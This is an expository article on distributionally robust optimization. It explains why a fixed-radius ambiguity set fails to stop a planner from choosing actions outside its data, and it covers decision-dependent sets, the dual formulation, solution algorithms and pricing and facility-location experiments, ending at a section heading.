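# Decision-Dependent Ambiguity Sets for Actions That Lead into Unfamiliar States

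## Why a fixed margin for model error does not restrain an optimizer

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for choosing an action when the probabilities of its outcomes are uncertain. A planner, meaning any person or program that picks one action from a set, uses a *world model*, a learned or hand-built model that predicts the distribution of outcomes of each action. The model's best prediction for an action is the *nominal distribution*. A planner that trusts the model fully picks the action with the lowest expected cost under its nominal distribution. A robust planner first draws an *ambiguity set* around each nominal distribution, which contains the outcome distributions the planner wants to guard against. It then judges each action by its *robust cost*, the highest expected cost under any distribution in the set.

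Write x for the action, Z for the uncertain outcome, c(x, Z) for the cost and 𝒫 for the ambiguity set. The robust planner solves a min-max problem:

min over x of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P c(x, Z) ]

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, Luo and Mehrotra (2018) describe the inner maximization as a move by nature, which picks the worst distribution in response to the planner's choice. Nature is a metaphor for this calculation, and the method does not assume the world is hostile.

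Distributionally robust optimization combines two older approaches, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) recount in their survey of that name. Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, minimizes expected cost under one known distribution. Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome in a set. The combined approach uses probabilities but considers many candidate distributions. It is usually traced to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

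Many current ambiguity sets are balls, which contain every distribution within a fixed distance, the *radius*, of the nominal one. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the usual difficulty in choosing the radius: a set that is too large leads to overcautious choices, and a set that is too small fails to protect. A planner that can choose actions unlike any in its data faces another difficulty, because a radius that is the same for every action may leave the planner's choice unchanged, however large the radius is.

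### Distances between distributions

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand and look for the cheapest plan for reshaping one pile into the other. For distributions P and Q,

W(P, Q) = the smallest possible E‖Z − Z′‖,

where Z follows P, Z′ follows Q, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing the two. (Other versions raise the distance to a higher power before averaging.) The *total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. It lies between 0 and 1.

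Wasserstein distance and total variation distance can disagree sharply, because total variation measures only how much probability is in the wrong place, not how far off the prediction is. Suppose a model predicts an outcome of exactly 1 and the true outcome is exactly 1.1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the event "the outcome is 1" has probability 1 under the prediction and 0 in truth. Now suppose the model predicts exactly 0, while the true outcome is 0 with probability 99% and 100 with probability 1%. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.

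For Wasserstein balls the robust cost often has a simple formula. Let L be the sensitivity of cost to outcomes, that is, the largest change in cost per unit of change in the outcome (mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant). A distribution within distance r of the nominal one differs from it by moving mass a distance of at most r on average, so it can raise the expected cost by at most r × L. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst case reaches this limit, or comes as close to it as one likes, when outcomes can take any value and the cost is a convex function of the outcome with finite L:

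robust cost = expected cost under the nominal distribution + r × L

If cost equals outcome, shifting the whole distribution by r produces the worst case, and so does shifting one hundredth of it by 100r. The term r × L is a safety margin added to the predicted cost.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner needs some margin even if its model is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Picking the highest estimate favors alternatives that are overestimated as well as ones that are good, so the chosen alternative's estimate is too high on average.

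The online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an illustration with three alternatives whose true values are all zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The gap grows with the number of alternatives, to about 1.5 for ten and about 2.0 for thirty.

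The expected disappointment shrinks when the alternatives really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation mistake that had made the effect look smaller. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the planner picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the planner picks the best alternative 98% of the time. The curse is therefore mainly a matter of overestimating the chosen alternative's value. This overestimate is largest when all three alternatives are equally good, even though no choice is then wrong.

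A planner that minimizes estimated cost picks the action with the lowest estimate. That estimate is never higher than the estimate for any given action, so on average it is no higher than that action's true cost. This includes the best action, so the lowest estimate is on average at or below the lowest true cost available. The action the planner picks cannot cost less than that, so its estimated cost is on average no higher than its true cost. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning. The mistake is common. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a decade of the journal *Management Science*. All but two had evaluated their policies with a model estimated from data, and the winner's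 curse biases such evaluations upward.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. If true values vary around zero with variance 1, and an estimate v carries noise of variance s², the corrected estimate is v / (1 + s²). When s² is the same for all alternatives, every estimate shrinks by the same factor, so the chosen alternative's value is no longer overestimated on average, but the choice stays the same. When s² differs between alternatives, the ranking can change. For example, an estimate of 3 with noise variance 9 shrinks to 0.3, while an estimate of 1 with noise variance 0.25 shrinks only to 0.8.

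A planner with limited data usually estimates the costs of some actions less accurately than others, and picking the lowest estimate tends to favor the actions it knows least about. Suppose twenty actions have the same true cost. The model has plenty of data on ten of them and estimates their costs with a standard error of 0.1. It has little data on the other ten, and their standard error is 1. If the errors are independent, normal and zero on average, the lowest estimate belongs to a poorly known action more than 99% of the time, and it lies about 1.5 below the true cost. Adding the same margin to all twenty estimates doesn't change which action the planner picks. If the margin is instead three times each action's standard error, the planner picks a poorly known action only about 2% of the time.

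### A worked example

A model's errors in unfamiliar states need not average out to zero. The model may extend a trend beyond the range where it holds, and then the error grows steadily in one direction. Suppose the action x is the speed setting of a machine, which can go from 0 to 4 but has so far been run only between 0 and 1. From those runs the model has learned that cost falls as the setting rises, and it predicts an expected cost of 5 − x everywhere. This is correct up to x = 1, but beyond that the true expected cost rises as 4 + 2(x − 1). At x = 4 the model predicts an expected cost of 1, when the true value is 10.

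For simplicity, suppose that the cost equals the outcome, so L = 1, and that outcomes are unbounded. Suppose also that the true distribution always has the same shape as the nominal one and differs only in position. The Wasserstein distance between them is then the size of the shift, which is zero within the range of the data and 3(x − 1) beyond it, or 9 at x = 4.

A planner that treats the model's predictions as correct picks x = 4. The predicted cost is 1, but the true cost is 10, the highest of any available action. The best action is x = 1, with a true cost of 4.

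If the planner's ambiguity set has a fixed radius e, the formula above gives each action x a robust cost of 5 − x + e. Adding a constant to a function does not move its minimum, so the planner still picks x = 4, even at e = 9, where the set is wide enough to contain the true distribution at every action.

Suppose instead that the radius is 0.5 on the data and 0.5 + 3(x − 1) beyond x = 1. The robust cost on the data is 5.5 − x, which falls as x increases. Beyond the data it is 5 − x + 0.5 + 3(x − 1) = 2.5 + 2x, which rises. The planner therefore picks x = 1, where the robust cost is 4.5.

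| Action x | Model's cost | True cost | Robust cost, fixed radius 0.5 | Robust cost, fixed radius 9 | Robust cost, widening radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 13 | **4.5** |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | **1.5** | **10** | 10.5 |

(Bold marks the planner's choice.)

*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) presents as a main benefit of the method that the optimal robust cost is an upper confidence bound on the real cost of the chosen action. In the column for radius 9, this bound holds exactly, since the planner computes a robust cost of 10 and incurs 10. The fixed margin has closed the gap between the computed and real costs, but the planner chooses the worst action on the list.

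Guarantees about the quality of the choice do not rule this out either. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (Qu, Jia and You, 2025) studies ambiguity sets whose center moves with the action while the radius r stays the same. It proves that, with high probability, the true cost of the chosen action exceeds the lowest achievable cost by at most 2Lr. The theorem assumes bounded outcomes, but the inequality needs only that the ambiguity sets contain the truth and that L is finite. The chosen action's true cost is then at most its robust cost, which is at most the best action's robust cost, which is at most 2Lr above the best action's true cost. In the example, the lowest achievable cost is 4 and 2Lr is 18, so the bound is 22, and every available action costs no more than that. The bound is informative when r is small, but a radius shared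 by all actions can be small only if every available action is close to a recorded one.

A *decision-dependent ambiguity set*, which Luo and Mehrotra write as 𝒫(x), is an ambiguity set whose center, radius or shape is a function of the action. In the example, even the fixed-radius set is decision-dependent, because its center depends on the action. Such dependence can take several forms, and the one that stops the planner at x = 1 is the widening of the set.

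### When the planner leaves the data

The example generalizes. Let m(x) be the expected cost that the model predicts, r(x) the radius, and L the sensitivity of cost to outcomes, so that the robust cost is m(x) + L × r(x). Let x₀ be the best action on the data by this measure, and suppose it lies at the edge. Moving a distance d beyond it lowers the robust cost exactly when

m(x₀) − m(x₀ + d) > L × [r(x₀ + d) − r(x₀)].

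Dividing both sides by d shows that the planner leaves the data when the predicted gain per unit of distance exceeds the radius's growth per unit of distance times L, the sensitivity of cost to outcomes. In the example, the predicted gain per unit and L are both 1, so the planner stays at x = 1 if the radius has a slope above 1, moves to x = 4 if the slope is below 1, and is indifferent if it is exactly 1. A fixed radius has slope 0, so the planner leaves the data for any positive predicted gain. The constant part of the radius has no effect because it appears on both sides and cancels.

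The sensitivity matters as much as the slope. If an error of one unit in the outcome changed the cost by only 0.2, a slope of 3 would add 0.6 to the cost per unit of distance. This is less than the predicted gain, which is still 1, so the planner would leave.

Restraint is also different from coverage, the property that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. A fixed radius of 9 covers the truth everywhere but does not restrain the planner. A radius of 0.5 + 2(x − 1) restrains the planner but does not cover the truth for any action beyond x = 1.5. The slope of 3 provides both here because it matches the rate at which the model's error grows. A real planner has to assume a bound on that rate.

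The comparison has to hold at every distance the planner can reach, not just at the edge of the data. Suppose the radius starts at 0.5, grows with a slope of 3 as before, and levels off at a ceiling of 3, which it reaches just past x = 1.8. Small steps away from x = 1 raise the robust cost. But at x = 4 the robust cost is 1 + 3 = 4, which is below 4.5, so an optimizer that searches the whole range chooses x = 4. The ceiling has to exceed 3.5 to prevent this. A measure of unfamiliarity that levels off far from the data can therefore fail for the actions where the planner needs it.

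The exact formula assumes, among other things, that outcomes are unbounded. If costs cannot exceed some maximum, the margin stops growing once the worst case reaches that maximum. In the example, with costs capped at 10 and a fixed radius of 9, the robust cost is 10 for every action, so the planner is indifferent between staying at x = 1 and going to x = 4.

The choice of distance also matters. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case over a total variation ball of radius r puts a weight of r on the highest possible cost. If costs have no upper bound, every action with a positive radius has infinite robust cost, so the example needs the Wasserstein distance. With costs capped at 10 and a model that predicts each cost with certainty, the robust cost under total variation is 10r + (1 − r)(5 − x). With any fixed r below 1, the planner still chooses x = 4. Beyond the data, the ball contains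 the true distribution only if r = 1, and then all actions have the same robust cost.

The rule also assumes that the same margin applies to every available action. Suppose we add an option to leave the machine off, at a known cost of 6 with no model error. A fixed radius above 5 then makes the planner switch the machine off, because every setting has a robust cost above 6. This restrains the planner, but it gives up x = 1, where the model is right and the true cost is 4. With a fixed radius below 5, the planner chooses x = 4 as before, so no fixed radius makes it choose x = 1.

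Finally, L has to be the same for every action. If it varies, a fixed radius can change the choice. Portfolio selection is the standard example. An investor who puts everything into one asset is more exposed to errors about that asset than one who spreads the money. Kuhn and colleagues report Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal's result that, as the radius of a Wasserstein ball goes to infinity, the best policy is to divide the capital equally among all assets. A fixed radius restrains the investor because concentration raises L. But the penalty depends on exposure, not unfamiliarity, so it treats two assets the same even if one has a century of price records and the other has a month.

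## Letting the ambiguity set depend on the action

With a separate ambiguity set 𝒫(x) for each action, the robust planner's problem becomes

min over x of [ f(x) + max over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P c(x, Z) ]

where f(x) is the part of the cost that the planner knows exactly. Luo and Mehrotra keep f(x) separate so that the formula also covers problems in two stages. A company might choose where to build warehouses, learn the demand, and then choose the cheapest deliveries. In that case f(x) is the building cost, and c(x, Z) is the cost of the best deliveries for the demand Z. Because f(x) has no effect on the inner maximization, the formulas below leave it out.

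### Changes in the world and changes in knowledge

An action can change the world, as when a higher price lowers demand or a new warehouse attracts customers who live near it. The optimization literature calls this *endogenous uncertainty*, and it motivates most of the work on decision-dependent sets. How much the planner knows about what will happen also depends on the action, because the planner's data cover some actions better than others.

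Either change can occur without the other. Someone choosing between rolling one die and rolling two faces very different distributions but knows both exactly, so the right radius is zero for each. Conversely, a manufacturer with records of 500 deliveries from one supplier and 5 from another needs a wider set for the second, even if the true distribution of delays is the same for both.

The radius of the ambiguity set should grow with unfamiliarity only when the action leads to states the decision maker knows less about. If the action changes the world in a way that the model predicts correctly, moving the center of the set is enough. Many actions both change the world and lead to less familiar states. For example, a shop that doubles its price lowers demand and also leaves the range of prices at which it has observed its customers. If its ambiguity set follows the predicted demand but keeps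 the same radius, the set is centered on an extrapolation but allows for no more error than at prices the shop has charged for years.

Some actions change what the planner will know later. Luo and Mehrotra mention work on chemical plants in which a company can first build a pilot plant to reduce its uncertainty about yields. Widening the ambiguity set for unfamiliar actions makes all of them less appealing, including those that would teach the planner something, and does not account for the value of that information.

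### Five families of sets

Luo and Mehrotra take five standard types of ambiguity set and let their parameters depend on x. In the main version of their theory, the outcome is one of N scenarios z₁, …, z_N. A distribution P is a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and the nominal distribution P₀ is a list p̂₁, …, p̂_N. The table gives the conditions that P must meet when outcomes are single numbers.

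| Family | Conditions on P |
|---|---|
| Moment bounds | l(x) ≤ E_P g(Z) ≤ u(x) for chosen functions g, and lower and upper limits on each p_k that may depend on x |
| Mean and covariance | (E_P Z − μ(x))² ≤ α(x) σ²(x) and E_P (Z − μ(x))² ≤ β(x) σ²(x) |
| Wasserstein distance | W(P, P₀) ≤ r(x) |
| φ-divergence | Σ p̂_k φ(p_k / p̂_k) ≤ η(x), for a convex function φ ≥ 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | largest gap between the cumulative probabilities of P and P₀ ≤ η(x) |

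The φ-divergences include several familiar measures, such as the total variation distance, which is given by φ(t) = |t − 1| / 2. Luo and Mehrotra suggest using moment sets when an earlier statistical analysis has estimated the moments. They find it easier to build algorithms for Wasserstein sets because the underlying problem is linear.

The mean-and-covariance family separates the two reasons for dependence. The functions μ(x) and σ²(x) describe how the action changes the outcome, while α(x) and β(x) describe how far off the estimates may be. Luo and Mehrotra point out that μ and σ² can stay constant while α and β vary, in which case the set changes only with how well the planner can estimate the distribution.

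In the Wasserstein, φ-divergence and Kolmogorov–Smirnov families, the center P₀ is the same for every action and only the radius varies. A world model's predictions change with the action, but they can be used with a fixed center if Z is the model's error and the prediction m(x) is part of the cost, so that c(x, Z) = m(x) + Z. The center then describes the errors the planner expects in familiar states, and r(x) sets how much worse they may be at x. The published version of Luo and Mehrotra's paper also allows the scenarios to change with x, which moves the center directly.

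The finite list of scenarios limits protection in unfamiliar states, because the expected loss under any distribution over the list is at most the loss in its worst scenario. If the list contains only errors that have already occurred, no radius protects against an error bigger than all of them. Many φ-divergences have the same limitation even without a list, because they are infinite for a distribution that gives probability to outcomes that P₀ rules out. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give probability to outcomes nobody has recorded, if the planner allows for such outcomes. Luo and Mehrotra also cover this case, letting outcomes lie anywhere in a region.

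Luo and Mehrotra do not specify the function r(x), but they suggest a way to estimate such functions. The planner tries several actions, collects outcomes under each, fits a statistical model of how the set's parameters vary with the action, and extrapolates it to other actions. This method can work well for parameters that describe the world, such as the effect of price on demand, but it is much less convincing for a radius meant to guard against extrapolation. In the machine example, the model makes no errors at the settings already tried, so a radius fitted to those errors would be the same at every setting, and the planner would choose the worst one.

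### Balls with a moving center

Noyan, Rudolf and Lejeune (2022), in *Distributionally robust optimization under a decision-dependent ambiguity set*, make the opposite choice to Luo and Mehrotra's Wasserstein family. Like the sets that Qu and colleagues use for pricing, theirs are balls of constant radius around a center that depends on the action:

𝒫(x) = { P : d(P, P₀(x)) ≤ r }

The distance d is an earth mover's distance, a generalization of the Wasserstein distance that allows other weights for moving probability. If every move has weight 1, however short, the result is the total variation distance. Noyan and colleagues apply their sets to machine scheduling and humanitarian logistics, where a planner's choices change the distribution they face.

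*Decision-dependent Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Fonseca and Junca, 2023) makes both the center and the radius of the ambiguity set depend on the action x. The set contains distributions of the cost, a single number, rather than distributions of the outcome. Given N recorded outcomes z₁, …, z_N, the center assigns probability 1/N to each of the costs c(x, z₁), …, c(x, z_N). The radius is ε × L(x), where ε is a constant and L(x) measures how sensitive the cost of action x is to the outcome.

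This radius follows because moving an outcome by a distance d changes the cost by at most L(x) × d. Two distributions of outcomes within ε of each other therefore produce distributions of costs within ε × L(x) of each other. If a ball of radius ε around the recorded outcomes contains the true distribution of outcomes, Fonseca and Junca's ball contains the true distribution of costs at every action.

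A radius of ε × L(x) varies with the action but doesn't measure unfamiliarity. The constant ε, which stands for the possible error about outcomes, is the same for an action the planner has taken a thousand times and for one it has never taken, so the radius varies only with L(x), the sensitivity of the cost to the outcome. In the machine example the sensitivity is 1 at every setting, so Fonseca and Junca's radius would be constant and the planner would choose a setting outside the data. But the bound holds separately at each action, so a planner can replace ε with a function r(x) that grows with unfamiliarity. The radius for costs is then r(x) × L(x), which reflects both how wrong the model may be and how much an error could change the cost.

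### The dual of the inner problem

The inner maximization ranges over infinitely many distributions. Duality replaces it with a minimization over a single number, and the derivation shows where the safety margin comes from.

Suppose the center of a Wasserstein ball gives probability 1/N to each of the recorded outcomes z₁, …, z_N. Every distribution P in the ball comes from moving these N pieces of probability. Let Z_i be the random place where probability from z_i ends up. The expected cost under P is the average over i of E c(x, Z_i), and the average over i of the expected distance moved, E‖Z_i − z_i‖, can be at most r(x).

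Now charge a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of distance. Because the average distance is at most r(x),

average of E c(x, Z_i) ≤ λ r(x) + average of E[ c(x, Z_i) − λ‖Z_i − z_i‖ ].

The term in square brackets cannot exceed its largest value over all possible outcomes z. Replacing it with that value gives a bound that no longer contains P. The bound is valid for every price λ, and the duality theorem shows that the lowest such bound is exact:

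robust cost at x = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ r(x) + (1/N) Σ_i max over z of [ c(x, z) − λ‖z − z_i‖ ] }

Luo and Mehrotra show that this result still holds when the radius depends on the action. The inner problem treats the action x as fixed, so r(x) is a constant and the standard theorem applies.

The best λ is the rate at which the robust cost rises with the radius. Suppose first that λ equals the sensitivity L(x). Moving away from z_i then never pays, because the extra cost is at most L(x) times the distance and the charge is exactly that. The inner maximum is c(x, z_i), and the bound becomes

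robust cost at x ≤ nominal expected cost + r(x) × L(x).

If the cost is convex in the outcome and outcomes are unbounded, no λ below L(x) gives a smaller upper bound, because in some direction the cost eventually rises faster than the penalty and the inner maximum is infinite. The inequality is then an equality, which gives the formula used in the machine example. In general, a smaller λ might give a smaller bound, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

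If costs have a maximum, λ = 0 is also worth considering. It makes movement free, and the bound is the highest possible cost at x. Fonseca and Junca prove that, for their set, the better of these two bounds is exact whenever the possible costs fill an interval:

robust cost at x = the smaller of [ nominal expected cost + ε × L(x) ] and [ highest possible cost at x ]

An ordinary Wasserstein ball over outcomes can have a lower robust cost than the penalty formula gives. Suppose the cost is 0 for outcomes up to 3, rises linearly to 10 at an outcome of 4, and stays there, so the sensitivity is 10. If the model predicts an outcome of exactly 0 and the radius is 0.5, the penalty formula gives a robust cost of 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. But the steep part is far from the prediction. The most damaging distribution within the ball moves one eighth of the probability from 0 to 4, which uses up the whole radius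 and gives an expected cost of 1.25. The dual gives the same value at λ = 2.5. The penalty is four times the exact margin because it applies the steepest slope everywhere.

The dual also explains why widening the set eventually has little effect when costs are bounded. For each λ, the dual expression is a straight line in the radius, and the robust cost is the lowest of these lines. Each further unit of radius therefore adds no more to the robust cost than the one before. If a planner widens its set steadily as it moves away from the data, the robust cost rises quickly at first and then levels off.

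The penalty formula can simplify computation. Fonseca and Junca tested it on portfolio choice, where the investor weighs the expected return against the average of the worst losses. When the Wasserstein distance is defined with squared distances, the ordinary ball leads to a nonconvex problem, which they solved by searching over λ and solving a convex problem for each value. Their own set leads directly to a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves quickly. In simulations with 30, 300 and 3,000 recorded returns, both sets produced portfolios that did about equally well on new data when ε was set to its best value.

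A second version of the problem assumes that no asset can lose more than its full value. In this version, the two sets have the same optimal robust cost, but with 10 assets and 300 recorded returns, the linear program has 6,312 variables for the ordinary ball and 312 for Fonseca and Junca's.

### Why a varying radius makes the search harder

If the ambiguity set is fixed and the cost is convex in the action x, each distribution in the set gives a convex function of x. The robust cost is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex too, and a method that keeps moving downhill finds the best action. This argument no longer holds when the set changes with x, because the maximum is then taken over different distributions for different actions.

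The robust cost in the penalty formula, m(x) + L × r(x), is convex if m and r are. The distance to the data is convex if the data fill a single interval, but not if they are several separate points. Suppose a planner has data only at x = 0 and x = 4, the model predicts a cost of 5 − x, L is 1, and the radius is 0.5 plus three times the distance to the nearest data point. The robust cost is 5.5 at x = 0, rises to 9.5 at x = 2 and falls to 1.5 at x = 4. A downhill search that starts near 0 stops at 0 and misses the much better action at 4, even though the planner has data there.

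A radius that levels off too low far from the data is not convex either, and tests with a weak optimizer can make it look safer than it is. An optimizer that only searches downhill stops at the edge of the data, so the planner appears cautious, but a more powerful search would take the planner far from the data.

The dual brings in a further difficulty. To solve for x and λ together, the planner minimizes

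λ r(x) + (1/N) Σ_i v_i, subject to c(x, z) − λ‖z − z_i‖ ≤ v_i for every i and every possible outcome z.

Each v_i stands for one of the inner maxima. With a constant radius, λ r is linear. With a varying radius, it is a product of two unknowns, which is not convex even if r(x) is a straight line. The same kind of product, a dual price times a function that defines the set, appears in all five of Luo and Mehrotra's families. They also cite a proof by Nohadani and Sharma that robust linear programs become NP-hard when the set depends on the action, even if the dependence is linear and the set has flat sides. (For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.)

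For yes-or-no choices, such as whether to open a warehouse, there is an exact way to remove the product. Let x be 0 or 1, let w stand for λ × x, and let M be an upper limit on λ. The planner adds the linear conditions

0 ≤ w ≤ M x and λ − M(1 − x) ≤ w ≤ λ.

The constraints force w to be 0 if x = 0 and to equal λ if x = 1. If the rest of the model is also linear, the result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers handle by branch and bound. They split the possible choices into groups, compute a lower limit on the cost in each, and discard groups that cannot contain the best choice.

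For continuous actions and outcomes, the constraint on v_i has to hold at infinitely many outcomes. Luo and Mehrotra use a *cutting-surface method*, which adds these constraints only as it needs them:

1. Start with an empty list of outcomes.
2. Find the best x, λ and v_i, imposing the constraints only at the outcomes on the list. This gives a candidate action.
3. For this candidate, search for the outcome that violates the constraints most.
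4. If the violation is within the tolerance, stop. Otherwise add the outcome to the list and return to step 2.

The method ends after finitely many rounds if all the functions are continuous and the actions, outcomes and dual variables stay within closed, bounded ranges. This guarantee also assumes a solver that can find the global optimum in step 2, which is nonconvex because it still contains the product λ r(x). If the solver finds only a local optimum, the final action meets the constraints, but a better one may exist.

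### A case with a simple answer

Sometimes the robust problem has the same form as the original one. A *standard quadratic problem* is to minimize xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix and the weights x₁, …, x_n are nonnegative and add up to 1. For example, if Q is the covariance matrix of asset returns, the solution is the portfolio with the lowest variance. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where Q is random and the planner knows only that its distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius θ.

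The cost xᵀQx is not linear in the weights, but it is linear in Q, so its expected value depends only on the mean of Q. Bomze and colleagues prove that the means of all the distributions in a Wasserstein ball themselves form a ball of radius θ around the nominal mean Q̄. The worst case is then a shift of Q̄ by θ in the direction that raises the cost most. If the distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries, this gives

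robust cost = xᵀQ̄x + θ xᵀx = xᵀ(Q̄ + θI)x,

where I is the identity matrix. The planner simply adds θ to each diagonal entry of Q̄ and solves the same type of problem as before. The added term xᵀx is smallest when all weights are equal, so a larger radius spreads the weights more evenly. A large enough θ even makes the problem convex.

Bomze and colleagues also reduce problems with decision-dependent radii to deterministic ones. The worst-case formula holds at each fixed x, so θ can be any function of x, but the resulting problem is not always quadratic. It stays quadratic if, for example, each asset has its own uncertainty d_i and θ(x) is the average of the d_i weighted by x_i². The term θ(x) xᵀx then equals Σ d_i x_i², so the planner adds d_i to the i-th diagonal entry.

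In portfolio choice, this corrects a weakness of the fixed radius, which penalizes concentration regardless of how much data the investor has. If two uncorrelated assets each have an estimated variance of 1, the robust investor with θ = 1 divides the money equally. With d₁ = 0.1 for the asset with a long price record and d₂ = 3 for the one with a short record, the diagonal entries are 1.1 and 4, and the investor puts about 78% into the asset with the long record.

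The robust problem is no harder in type than the original, but standard quadratic problems are themselves NP-hard in general. In Bomze and colleagues' experiments on finding the heaviest fully connected group in a network, run times peaked when the nominal objective and the penalty mattered about equally.

### Experiments on pricing and facility location

*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) examines whether this dependence is worth the extra computation. It compares ambiguity sets that depend on the action with fixed ones on two problems. In the newsvendor problem, a seller chooses prices and order quantities for several products. In the facility location problem, a company chooses which sites to open, and the open sites affect how much customers buy.

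Their sets limit the mean and the second moment (the average square) of demand. For a product j, the center follows an assumed formula,

nominal mean demand = μ̄_j × (1 + Σ_i u_ij s_i),

where μ̄_j is an estimate from the data, s_i is the price of product i, and the coefficients u_ij are known. A product's own price lowers its demand, and the prices of its substitutes raise it. A similar formula gives the variance. The facility problem uses the same formulas, with 1 for an open site and 0 for a closed one in place of prices. The fixed set has all coefficients equal to zero, so a planner that uses it ignores the effect of its choices on demand.

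For the newsvendor problem, Rahimian and Mehrotra generated 25 training sets of 100 demand scenarios for three products and evaluated each solution on 30 test sets of 500 scenarios. The moving sets lowered the cost on new data by up to 11% on average. They also reduced *post-decision disappointment*, the amount by which the cost on new data exceeds the robust cost computed in advance, by up to 65%. In the facility problem, with 10 sites and 20 customers, they lowered the cost on new data by up to 7% on average.

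These gains are probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, because the plots of the cost and disappointment differences show the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals for the mean difference. An upper end above zero does not by itself rule out a mean of zero. Disappointment fell partly because the moving sets led to lower costs on new data, and partly because they tended to produce higher robust costs in advance, so the planner expected a worse result.

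Average disappointment was positive with both kinds of set. If a set contains the distribution that produced the test data, the expected cost is no higher than the robust cost, so this result indicates that the sets often missed that distribution. One reason may be that the planner considers only the 100 demand scenarios in its training set, while new demands can take other values.

The design favors the moving sets. The test demands follow the same formula and coefficients that define those sets, so only the planner using them has the correct model of how prices affect demand. In the facility problem, Rahimian and Mehrotra also made remote sites more attractive to customers. They explain that otherwise both planners would tend to open the same sites near dense groups of customers, and the comparison would show little.

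The experiments therefore measure the value of centering the ambiguity set correctly. In the newsvendor problem, the gain grew with the effect of prices on mean demand and hardly changed with their effect on the variance. This pattern held when the set allowed a wider range of second moments. In the facility problem, the variance effect did matter, but wide tolerances could shrink the gain because they push both planners toward similar cautious choices.

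None of this tests a radius based on unfamiliarity. The sets allow the mean to deviate by a fixed percentage, so their absolute width shrinks when predicted demand falls, whether or not anyone has charged that price before. A test of unfamiliarity would train the model on a narrow range of prices, let true demand depart from the formula outside that range, and compare a constant tolerance with one that widens there. Rahimian and Mehrotra's planner uses a formula that is correct at every price, so it never faces such a departure.

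The run times are more relevant to unfamiliarity-based sets, because the difficulty comes from multiplying dual prices by functions of x, and any set that varies with x can introduce such products. Rahimian and Mehrotra's own algorithm splits the problem by scenario. It picks an action and dual prices, checks in each scenario whether it has underestimated the cost, and adds linear constraints that rule out the error. For the newsvendor, the cost within a scenario is itself nonconvex, because the price multiplies the number of unsold units. The algorithm therefore divides the possible actions into regions, finds a linear lower bound on the cost in each, and derives a constraint valid in all of them.

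On newsvendor problems with two or three products and 500 to 5,000 scenarios, this algorithm solved every case with a moving set within an hour, with average times from 17 seconds to 24 minutes. The commercial solver Gurobi, given the whole problem at once, solved none of the five largest cases at either tolerance level. With fixed sets, both methods averaged less than a minute. Rahimian and Mehrotra report run-time ratios of 2 to 25 for medium and large newsvendor problems and 2 to 12 for facility location.

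The facility ratio compares the same algorithm on both types of set. For fixed sets, however, that algorithm is far from the fastest choice, as these average times for 500 scenarios show:

| Sites | Moving set, split by scenario | Moving set, whole problem | Fixed set, split by scenario | Fixed set, whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 259 s | 201 s | 78 s | 5.5 s |
| 15 | 1,339 s | 1,059 s | 221 s | 25 s |
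| 20 | 7,540 s | none solved in 4 hours | 765 s | 69 s |

(Times are from Rahimian and Mehrotra, for the setting in which a site's pull on customers fades faster with distance.)

With the fastest method for each type of set, all the reported facility problems took about 30 to 280 times as long to solve with ambiguity sets that depend on the action as with fixed sets. A planner that switched from fixed sets would notice the slowdown.

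An unfamiliarity-based radius could be harder or easier to handle than these cases. It could be harder because Rahimian and Mehrotra's sets depend on the action through linear and quadratic functions, while the distance to the nearest of thousands of data points has a local minimum at each point. It could be easier when the penalty formula applies and L is known, because there is no dual variable to solve for and computing the robust cost of an action takes one evaluation of the model and one of the radius. The planner still has to search a nonconvex function, but a planner with a neural network as its world model has to do that anyway.

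## How wide the set must be at each action

A planner that widens its ambiguity set for actions far from the data needs a radius for each action. The sets must be wide enough at every action, because nobody knows beforehand which one the optimizer will choose. *Uniform coverage* means that, with a stated probability such as 95%, the ambiguity sets for all available actions simultaneously contain the true distributions.

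### A radius from recorded outcomes

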